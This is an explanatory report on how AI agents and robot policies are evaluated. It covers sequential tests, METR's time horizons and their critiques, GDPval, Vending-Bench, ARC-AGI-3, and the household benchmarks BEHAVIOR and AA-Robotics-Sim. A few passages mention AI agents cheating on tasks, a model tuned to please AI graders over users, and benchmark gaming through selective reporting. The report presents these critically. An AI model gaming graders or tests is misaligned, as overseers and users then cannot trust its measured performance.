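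The team applied the test to results from real robots to see when it would have stopped. In a towel-folding experiment, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 runs and the other in 92%. The test would have needed only 19 to 23 runs of each, depending on the maximum number of runs set in advance. In another experiment, two policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 runs each, and the test reached no decision. That was the right outcome, because under the formula for fixed-size tests, detecting a gap of that size takes nearly 500 runs per policy.

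Snyder and colleagues report that their method needs up to 32% fewer runs than competing sequential tests. The saving over a fixed-size test is large when one policy is much better than the other, but it can be zero when they are close, which is when developers most need help.

Another way to save runs is to choose the most informative test conditions. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) varies an object's position, the table's height and a camera's location. Its program starts with 30 randomly chosen set-ups and fits a statistical model that predicts the robot's score in all the others. It then repeatedly picks the set-up expected to be most informative, has someone run the robot there, and updates the model.

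To check the method, the researchers ran one type of policy in every feasible set-up on three tabletop tasks, 2,331 runs in all. They replayed the recorded results as though a tester had been choosing set-ups one at a time. With a limit of 100 runs, active choice typically matched the accuracy of random choice with 20 to 40 fewer runs. The replay assumes that a robot would get the same score each time in the same set-up, which the researchers judged to be nearly true for their policies. The method maps where one policy works and fails, so the result doesn't show that it would identify the better of two policies in fewer runs. A tester also can't simply average the scores, because the program is designed to pick an unrepresentative set of set-ups.

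### A careful robot study

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) combines many of these precautions. It tests whether training a robot policy on many tasks before specialising it in one works better than training it only on that one. The Toyota Research Institute carried out 1,800 runs on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation, and published the raw evaluation data so others can check the analysis.

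Each policy got 50 real runs or, with a few exceptions, 200 simulated runs for every task and type of condition. For the real runs, the operator set up a scene by matching the camera view to a reference image, ran every policy once from that scene in random order, and moved on to the next scene. Gradual changes in lighting or the robot therefore affected all policies about equally. The operator didn't know which policy was running.

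Operators recorded progress by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs, including some from earlier rounds. These reviewers disagreed with 2.3% of the success verdicts and 6.3% of the answers overall. The researchers used sequential tests to compare success rates and made the criteria stricter when comparing more than two policies on a task. They aimed for tasks with success rates near 50%, because a task that every policy passes or fails doesn't show which policy is better.

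When the researchers combined the results across tasks, the policies with broad training did better. The results on single tasks were much less clear. Across 16 simulated tasks from the broad training, the specialised version of the broadly trained policy was significantly better on three in normal conditions and on ten in altered conditions. It was significantly worse on one task in each set of conditions.

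This is roughly what we should expect from the sample sizes. When success rates are near 50%, the formula for fixed-size tests puts the smallest gap that can be reliably detected at about 28 percentage points with 50 runs per policy, and about 14 with 200. So even this unusually large study could miss differences on individual tasks that would matter to a user.

The statistics also can't show why a policy failed. The policy that did badly at turning a cup upside down succeeded in 33.5% of its 200 runs. The researchers examined those runs and found that the robot never left its starting position in 89 of them.

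More runs of the same policies wouldn't resolve two problems with the study. Its intervals apply to particular trained policies and leave out chance variation in training, so training the same kind of policy again might give a different result. After completing the evaluations, the researchers also found an error in how they had processed the training data.

### The bill

Liao and colleagues needed about a minute for each real run, including the time to set up the next scene. At that rate, the 712 runs needed to distinguish a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time would take about 12 hours for one short tabletop task. Measuring rare harms would require many more runs.

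Household simulations require computing time instead of an operator's time. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) estimates that 1,000 BEHAVIOR runs would take 1,275 hours, or 53 days, if done one after another. Split evenly among eight GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, they would take about 159 hours. The developers' improved software finished them in 18.1 hours, so they could test a new version every day. That figure leaves out some of the computing, because the eight GPUs ran the simulation and the robot's policy while a separate service ran the large model that supervised it. Even at that speed, 16,500 runs, enough to separate the top two teams of 2025, would take more than 12 days per team.

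Repetition also drives up the cost of testing software agents. Li, Ko and colleagues needed 182,520 attempts to compare 18 models. At an assumed ten cents per attempt, they would cost about $18,000.

Robots controlled by a large language model can cost far more per run. He and colleagues report that the GPT-6 Astra system used an average of more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task on BEHAVIOR, including its study of demonstrations. The developers estimate a cost of about $1 per million tokens, because roughly 98% of the tokens are text the model has already processed. At that rate, the system costs more than $70 per task, or $7,000 for all 100 tasks. Running the tasks one at a time would take nearly four weeks. The system studies the demonstrations only once per task, so further runs would be cheaper.

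At that price, the developers ran each task once. The system succeeded on 37 of the 100 tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 47%.

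## Measuring long and open-ended work

The calculations so far count each run as a success or a failure. That works for putting a mug on a coaster, but suppose a town council asks an agent where to build a cycle lane, a job that would take a planner two weeks. Several routes could be defensible, and some may be better than others, so a grader can't mark the answer right or wrong against a key. If the agent relies on old traffic counts on the first day, they affect all its later work. A human reference is also expensive, since timing four planners would take eight weeks of paid work for a single test item.

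METR has mostly kept to tasks that a program can check and has made them longer. Other groups measure the quality of the work, the profit earned or how fast the agent learns, instead of scoring each task as a pass or fail.

### The time-horizon method

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

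1. **Time people.** METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours.
2. **Run the agent.** Staff choose and adjust a harness on a small set of development tasks, then run the agent six times on each task in a larger set. They check suspicious runs for cheating and rescore them if necessary.
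3. **Fit a curve.** A logistic curve relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of human time.
4. **Read off the horizon.** This is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. Suppose $h$ is 60 minutes and $\beta$ is 0.6. For 80% success, the left side is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so $\log_2(60/t) \approx 2.31$ and $t$ is about 12 minutes. The same agent would succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

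The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. Results also vary between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

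### Running out of long tasks

The table gives METR's estimates for some well-known models. The Mythos figure comes from *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by the cognitive scientist Marcus, and the others come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by Lee (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
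| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a more recent doubling time of about four months.

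The latest figures in the table are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, which is more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the four-month rate. Locating the 50% point requires tasks that the agent usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. If an agent completes nearly everything, many different horizons fit the results almost equally well.

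To keep up with newer models, METR expanded the test in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR (2026) still acknowledged in announcing the change that relatively few tasks were beyond the newest models. By March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, was calling the test nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

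In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a replacement for METR's old time horizon graph. The new graph adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker on tasks that need judgment than on coding. METR estimated how long people would need for the added long tasks, which raises the test's ceiling but makes the human times less certain.

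### Disputes about the human timings

Even on the earlier tasks, the human times are based on few measurements. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR typically collected about four attempts per task and used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable timing. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR also timed a biased sample of people, drawn from its staff's peers. METR agrees that its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

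Errors of this kind affect the size of the horizon more than its growth. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

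The trend could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and the newest models' horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption behind the standard curve that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the data, difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal distances on METR's graph don't always represent equal gains in ability, though Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown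 exponentially.

This also complicates attempts to save money on timing people. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates each task's difficulty from AI models' results, then uses tasks with known human times to convert that difficulty into human time. But where short and longer tasks are about equally hard for AI models, the results contain little information about whether a task takes a person three minutes or twenty.

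### Disputes about the tasks

*How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics were public, so a developer could improve a model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps unintentionally. The larger set of tasks eases the shortage, but public topics remain a risk in any test that developers watch closely.

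METR's tasks also come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In its 2025 comparison of other fields, horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year. METR therefore says that an eight-hour software horizon doesn't mean AI can do every eight-hour job.

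Marcus objects that the 50% threshold is too low for work that has to be reliable. METR also reports 80% horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate. It doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. In the worked example, an agent with a 60-minute horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take people about 18 seconds, and a single faulty task could ruin the estimate.

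The most serious criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. Witkin cites a list that METR published: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom limited, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR accepts these limits. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when graders judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

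Company data suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent with a 16-hour horizon and the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example would succeed on about 81% of three-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because the models differ and OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates. Success also depends heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of the time at launching it.

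Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's graph greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The data support the first claim better than the second. A logistic curve fitted to OpenAI's four figures, with the same slope in both months, gives a 50% horizon of roughly 40 minutes in March and two and a half hours in October. That is about two doublings in seven months, close to METR's rate. For 80% success between June and October, Naam finds much slower growth than the forecasts predicted, so whether the gap is growing depends on the success level and the months chosen.

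### Cost and expert judgment

METR has also proposed a measure based on spending rather than pass or fail. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which a person and an AI agent produce the same improvement, and below it the agent is cheaper.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR measured the expenditure horizons of six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Each model had up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already fast entry, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

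A pass mark of 2% would have failed all four and hidden these differences. But the human cost is very uncertain, since it comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. The method also works only when everyone agrees on a single number to measure the result, and a plan for a cycle lane has no such number.

Asking experts to compare finished work avoids that requirement. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. An expert in the occupation compares an AI model's version with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. At launch, the best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons.

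This method can reward clear writing, sensible priorities and a good layout, and it allows for any number of good answers. However, it is slow and expensive, and experts may disagree. A win rate doesn't show how bad the losing work was. A model that wins 60% of comparisons but gives dangerous advice when it loses could outrank one that wins 55% and loses only narrowly. Because the expert sees only the finished document, the comparison gives little evidence of whether the agent checked its facts or guessed correctly.

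OpenAI now uses a second, internal version of GDPval, which appeared in its launch graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Outsiders cannot easily check an internal test. Replacing the experts with a model judge would make comparisons cheaper, but Zvi considers Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

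Experts can also judge work against an absolute standard. In METR's November update, AI models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs for usefulness and found none useful, whereas a comparison between two models' designs would still have produced a winner.

### A simulated business

Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can keep a small business going. The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine. It has to find products, email suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. The score is the value of the agent's cash and stock at the end. A run can use more than 20 million tokens, far more than a model can process at once, so the agent has to keep useful notes.

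Early choices here affect later results, unlike in a set of separate tasks. An agent that spends most of its money on unpopular drinks in the first week has less to spend on better stock later. In the first results, from 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for one person who tried the task once. But in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with less than it started with. Agents misread delivery dates or forgot orders, and some never recovered from a small mistake. These models are long out of date, so the figures illustrate the measure but are no guide to current agents.

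A final balance captures degrees of success and the lasting effects of mistakes, which a pass-or-fail score would hide. But it doesn't show which decision caused a loss, and a few lucky orders can raise it. The simulator also uses a formula to calculate how many customers would buy a drink at each price, so an agent could profit from a quirk in that formula that wouldn't exist in a real shop.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

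Models can often use knowledge from training on professional tasks. Chollet (2026) designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well an agent learns something new. It consists of abstract, turn-based games that require no language or outside knowledge. The games come without instructions, so the agent has to discover what its actions do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. One game resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols.

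To set a human standard, the organisers tested about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The score therefore depends on how much trial and error an agent needs, whereas a completion check would give the same credit to an agent that tried every possible move. People can solve all the games, but not everyone who tried one finished it. As with METR's timings, the baseline leaves out those who failed, which makes it a harder target.

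In March 2026, the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By late July, a system called Tycho had scored 100% on the public demonstration games, which developers can study in advance, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra then reached 99.9% on a set that isn't fully public. At its maximum reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

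Those results depend heavily on the harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. The 99.9% score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. At the low reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% in the other. Much of what looks like poor learning in the standard harness may therefore be a failure to write down what the model had already learned. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

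ARC-AGI-3 is designed to isolate learning, which makes it less realistic. Its games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra's score proof of general intelligence and is looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

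## What household task success rates show

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that robots "succeed in only 12% of real household tasks", and the figure has been widely repeated. The test behind it used neither a physical robot nor a real home.

Later in the same chapter, the report correctly calls BEHAVIOR-1K a simulation benchmark and gives a 12.4% success rate for Robot Learning Collective, the independent team that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR competition. The team also describes the competition as 50 long household tasks in "photo-realistic simulation". The word "real" may refer to the tasks, which the benchmark's developers chose by asking people what they wanted a robot to do.

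Stanford HAI contrasts the 12% with a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench and concludes that there is a wide gap between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes. The contrast is better evidence that long tasks are hard than that homes are hard to work in, because RLBench is a simulation too and its tasks are short. People took 6.6 minutes on average to demonstrate one of the 2025 BEHAVIOR tasks.

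The word "robots" is also too broad, because 12.4% was the winner's rate among 18 entries. On the public test cases, the median entry on BEHAVIOR's leaderboard completed about 1% of its runs, and five entries never completed a task. Entrants could train on 200 demonstrations of every task, and the test changed only the positions of the robot and the objects. A robot in an unfamiliar home would have neither advantage. But flaws in the simulated physics may make some chores harder than they really are. The true rate for homes in 2025 could therefore have been lower or higher than 12%.

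The winner's Q-score was 0.26, meaning it met 26% of goal conditions on average. The Q-score doesn't measure quality, although Stanford HAI takes this result to mean that the robot met a quarter of its objectives "at an acceptable quality".

### The 2026 competition

The 12% figure is also out of date. BEHAVIOR held a second competition in 2026, and the organisers ran the leading entries on 20 hidden test cases for each of 100 tasks. A paper by He and colleagues, whose team IF1001 came second, lists the top six entries from the official leaderboard.

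| Entry | Tasks | Q-score | Full-task success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective (2025 winner) | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| The North Star (2026 winner) | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | 100 | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| Anyverse | 100 | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| Autolab | 100 | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| XYRobot | 100 | 0.484 | 28.9% |

A Huawei team, also called The North Star, came fourth in 2025 with a success rate of 7.6%. With 2,000 runs per entry, the 2026 winner's lead of seven percentage points is far larger than chance would explain, but the gap between second and third place is not. The 2026 winner also got further in its failed runs, meeting about 39% of the goal conditions on average, compared with 16% for the 2025 winner.

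### Progress on the same tasks

Some of the rise could come from changes in the test. The 2026 edition had a tighter time limit and seven simulated homes instead of three. But half of its tasks were the same 50 used in 2025, which allows a more direct comparison.

He and colleagues scored their own system on each half, using the public test cases. It completed 38.1% of runs on the old tasks and 43.8% on the new ones. The new tasks were probably a little easier, since people took about 306 seconds on average to demonstrate them, compared with 397 for the old ones. In 2025, the highest success rate of any entry on the public cases for the old tasks was 14.4%. The best systems have therefore improved greatly on the same chores, despite having less time to do them.

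Robot Learning Collective entered again with an improved version of its 2025 policy. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the policy's Q-score on the 50 shared tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371. The team had trained the policy for longer, added demonstrations of the 50 new tasks and fixed several errors, but can't say how much each change contributed. It used a single trained model for all 100 tasks, compared with four for 50 tasks the year before. The team finished ninth despite the large improvement.

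This progress doesn't necessarily extend to other chores. IF1001's developers first trained one model on all 100 tasks, and it completed 21.3% of runs. Seventeen of the tasks start in the same kitchen, so the robot's first view doesn't always identify the task. The developers sorted the tasks into 17 groups, so that no two tasks in a group started in the same room of the same house, and trained an add-on for each group. That raised the success rate to 26.9%. Further changes, including settings chosen for each task, raised it to 40.9%. The system did equally well on the hidden cases, so the tuning worked in new layouts, but the hidden cases used the same 100 tasks.

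Even a change in layout can make a policy fail. Larchenko and colleagues' policy for cooking bacon had a Q-score of 0.757 in 2025 and zero in 2026. In seven of the ten public test cases, the bacon tray was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 centimetres below its height in every training demonstration. The policy also scored zero in the other three cases, so the lower shelf may not fully explain the drop.

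### Self-reported scores

Because computing time was limited, the organisers retested only the top few entries. The other scores, including Robot Learning Collective's, come from the teams' own runs on public test cases, and such scores can be much higher than the official results. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, which describes the system that Anyverse entered, reports a success rate of 45.4% on the public cases, but the official rate on the hidden cases was 32.0%. The rate for a simpler version of the system fell from 40.6% to 30.9%. However, the published and submitted versions may have differed, and IF1001's score barely changed between the two sets of cases.

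Selecting the best runs can inflate a score even more. When He and colleagues counted only their best result for each public test case across all their evaluations, their success rate rose from 40.9% to 79.5%. They present the higher figure as an optimistic upper bound, not as the performance of any one system. BEHAVIOR's rules prohibit submitting such a score and require a single attempt at each case.

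### Language models as robot controllers

During 2026, general-purpose language models began to compete with policies trained for particular robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) described tests in which several models controlled robot bodies, including a simulated humanoid and a physical four-legged robot. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that the models made progress on 40 simulated tabletop tasks but completed at most 5.5% of full tasks.

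In September, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, with 50 runs of each. The model received three camera views and the robot's position, and chose where each gripper should go next. Ordinary software turned those targets into joint movements. Astra completed 22.5% of runs and ranked above all 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. The best of these, DM0.5, completed 19.3%. Unlike the trained policies, Astra had the advantage of a written description of each task and its scoring stages.

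The average conceals large differences between types of task. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and altered scenes | 30.5 | 11.0 |
| New instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| Many steps | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 |

The tasks with new instructions test transfer most directly. According to *RoboDojo*, they require skills that appear in the training data, but in different contexts. DM0.5 nearly always failed them, so its skills were tied closely to the tasks it had practised. Astra did far better without any training on RoboDojo's demonstrations. GPT-5.5 completed only 0.9% of runs with the same controls, so Astra's result doesn't hold for language models in general.

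A better harness helped Astra further. In October, *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) tested a new harness that beat every entry on the public leaderboard, including Astra's direct control, on 22 of the 42 tasks. The success rate for stacking blocks according to a spoken-style instruction rose from 40% to 100%. But the success rate for putting pens in a holder was only 14% with the new harness, compared with 42% for the best trained policy. RoboDojo's tasks are mostly short manipulation exercises, so these results are only indirect evidence about housework.

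Larchenko and colleagues used Astra for longer household tasks in the BEHAVIOR competition. On 14 tasks it had a Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their trained policy. The gap would be smaller on a random set of tasks, because the team let Astra practise 27 tasks and then chose 14 on which the trained policy was weak and Astra had either done better in trials or using it risked little. Using Astra for those 14 tasks raises the average over all 100 by only about 0.07, from 0.39 to about 0.47. The team's official entry scored 0.446 because it included only 106 of Astra's 140 runs.

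Astra also had a lot of help during practice. It could save the simulation just before a difficult step, try the step, check which goal conditions it had met, and try again. It could compare its movements with human demonstrations and write notes for later. In the test, it kept its notes and the practice conversation but could no longer save and restore the scene. Practice transferred to new layouts to some extent. During the final two days of development, 8 of 17 first attempts in an unfamiliar layout succeeded.

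These runs took about 17 times as long as the simulated events they covered, and each cost tens of dollars. The simulation paused whenever Astra was thinking. In a real kitchen, a pan would keep heating and a tilted jug would keep pouring.

### Laundry, dishes and a toy piano

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, a test with more familiar chores. Nine language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on ten household and light industrial tasks. The models write code to move the robot, while separate software keeps it balanced. Each model has five practice runs per task and may keep the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task ten times, each with a different room, lighting, layout and task details. This tests transfer to new scenes, but not to new kinds of task.

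GPT-6.2 Astra came first. It fully succeeded in 61 of 100 runs and scored 71.0 out of 100 with partial credit included. Claude Fable 5.2 followed with 43 successes and a score of 57.5. Yet no model finished a run with any laundry in the washing machine, and the nine models succeeded in only five of 90 attempts to put a single dish in a dishwasher rack.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 runs. Forty of those successes came from four tasks that it completed every time: playing a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part on a conveyor, and walking to a goal without disturbing packages. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 runs, with no successes on the laundry task. For someone who wants a robot to do the laundry, that result is more informative than the overall success rate.

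The scores are changing quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 46.1 on the same test, and the version released in November scored 25 points higher. Claude Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high as Fable 5.1.

### Failures of grasping and planning

On AA-Robotics-Sim, the models had the most difficulty using the robot's hands. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf involved squeezing it between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. That can work for a box, but it is a poor way to pick up a shirt or slot a plate into a rack.

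Zhang and colleagues describe an even clearer gap between choosing the right action and carrying it out. In a task based on mahjong, Astra picked the correct tile to match its opponent's but still failed all 50 runs, while the best trained policy succeeded 90% of the time. When building a tower, Astra knocked over the blocks it had already stacked while reaching for the next one.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, measured the causes of failure in simulated kitchen tasks. They ran 20 tasks from RoboCasa365 five times each, using a language model to plan the steps and a VLA to carry them out. The VLA succeeded 80% of the time on single skills, but the whole system completed only 19 of the 100 runs. They traced each of the 81 failures to the earliest error that the robot never corrected.

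| Cause | Share of failures | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 53.1% | The gripper misses or misaligns with the object |
| Navigation and position | 25.9% | The robot stops where its arm can't work properly |
| Planning | 21.0% | The planner picks the wrong object or loses track of progress |

Manipulation may matter even more than this table suggests. A run that fails because of a planning error counts as a planning failure, even if the robot would have dropped the object later. Compounding could explain much of the fall from 80% to 19%, because seven steps that each succeed 80% of the time would all succeed only 21% of the time.

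The other causes still matter. Wang and colleagues left the VLA unchanged but added guidance from demonstrations, a visual memory, and tools for correcting the positions of the base and gripper. The new system completed 49% of runs on new test cases, compared with 18% for the original.

As planning improves, manipulation accounts for more of the remaining failures. Larchenko and colleagues reviewed ten BEHAVIOR tasks in both years and found that full success rose from 20% to 36%. Failures caused by doing steps in the wrong order fell from 13.0 to 6.7 runs (a run with several causes is split among them), while dexterity failures rose from 29.8 to 32.2. The researchers saw the policy recover from fumbles more often than before, so its manipulation may not have become worse. More runs now reach the difficult grasps.

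### Results from physical robots

The humanoid-robot company Figure AI reports a 56% success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% without its human-behaviour data. Testing in homes the robot has never seen is a much stronger check of transfer than rearranging objects in a familiar simulated kitchen. The comparison is more direct evidence that the data helps than of a general success rate for housework, because that rate would depend on which chores the company chose.

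*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* also includes physical trials on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, with each policy attempting each task 20 times. The developers' policy succeeded in 57.9% of its 240 runs and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 26.7%, a difference too large to be due to chance. But the developers chose the tasks and ran the tests themselves, and the robot didn't have to move between rooms.

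The same developers tested how well a robot making pour-over coffee recovered from mistakes. At two steps involving the paper filter, the policy alone recovered from 14 of 100 failures at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. Adding a component that used the history of the failed attempt raised these numbers to 94 and 82. A robot's success rate can therefore depend heavily on whether it detects a mistake and changes its next attempt.

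Wang and colleagues' additions also raised the number of successes on two physical tasks from 5 to 13 out of 20. Changing the harness alone can have a large effect too. Laurente-Ticong describes a test in which Astra controlled physical arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with its original controls and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With new software that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded every time, in a median of 4 minutes.

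Some results from physical robots show that a robot can do a task but not how often it succeeds. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, such as opening a door with a key and hanging up a buttoned shirt. He expected them to take years, but the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robot also peeled an orange, but the company didn't count this as a success because using a tool broke the rules.

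Completing a challenge shows that a robot can do the task, but not how often it succeeds. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows a physical Unitree G1 tidying a kitchen it had never seen and fetching medicine that was out of view. Astra decides what to do and calls ready-made skills for walking, picking up objects and opening drawers. Tidying an unfamiliar kitchen is a real example of transfer, but two demonstrations are too few to establish a success rate.

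In February 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI did a broader, task-by-task review that included laundry, tidying and cooking. It considered only robots that act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because they follow scripts or a person steers them. For each task, it assessed the best-performing robot, whether a humanoid, an arm or a wheeled machine. This is a good way to map which tasks at least one robot can do, but it doesn't show what a single household robot can do, because the best machine for folding clothes may be unable to cook.

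### Why there is no single scale

The table compares the main measured results.

| Result | Setting | Tasks | Runs | Tester | What may be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.4% success (2025 BEHAVIOR winner) | Simulated homes | 50 | 500 | Organisers | How often the winner finished practised tasks in new layouts |
| 48.2% success (2026 BEHAVIOR winner) | Simulated homes | 100 | 2,000 | Organisers | The same, for a different set of tasks and a tighter time limit |
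| Q-score of 0.639 (GPT-6 Astra) | Simulated homes | 14 | 140 | Competing team | Astra can do well after practice on some tasks where a trained policy is weak |
| 22.5% success (GPT-6 Astra) | Simulated manipulation | 42 | 2,100 | Zhang and colleagues | Astra handles new instructions well but lacks precision |
| 61% success (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Simulated rooms | 10 | 100 | Artificial Analysis | Walking and reasoning are far ahead of grasping |
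| 49% success (VLA with added tools) | Simulated kitchens | 20 | 100 | Developers | Better planning and positioning help an unchanged VLA |
| 57.9% success (developers' policy) | Physical tabletops | 12 | 240 | Developers | The policy beats $\pi_{0.5}$ on these tasks |

These success rates can't be compared directly, because each is an average over tasks that the evaluators chose. If Artificial Analysis replaced its piano and abacus tasks with two more loads of laundry, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate would probably fall from 61% to about 41% with no change in the model. An overall success rate for housework would have to weight tasks by how often people need them done, and none of these tests does that.

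Preparation differs just as much. The BEHAVIOR entrants had 200 demonstrations of each task, the models on AA-Robotics-Sim had five practice runs, and Astra started on RoboDojo with a written description. To someone who wanted help with a chore the developers hadn't thought of, a 40% success rate after thousands of demonstrations would mean something very different from 40% on a first attempt.

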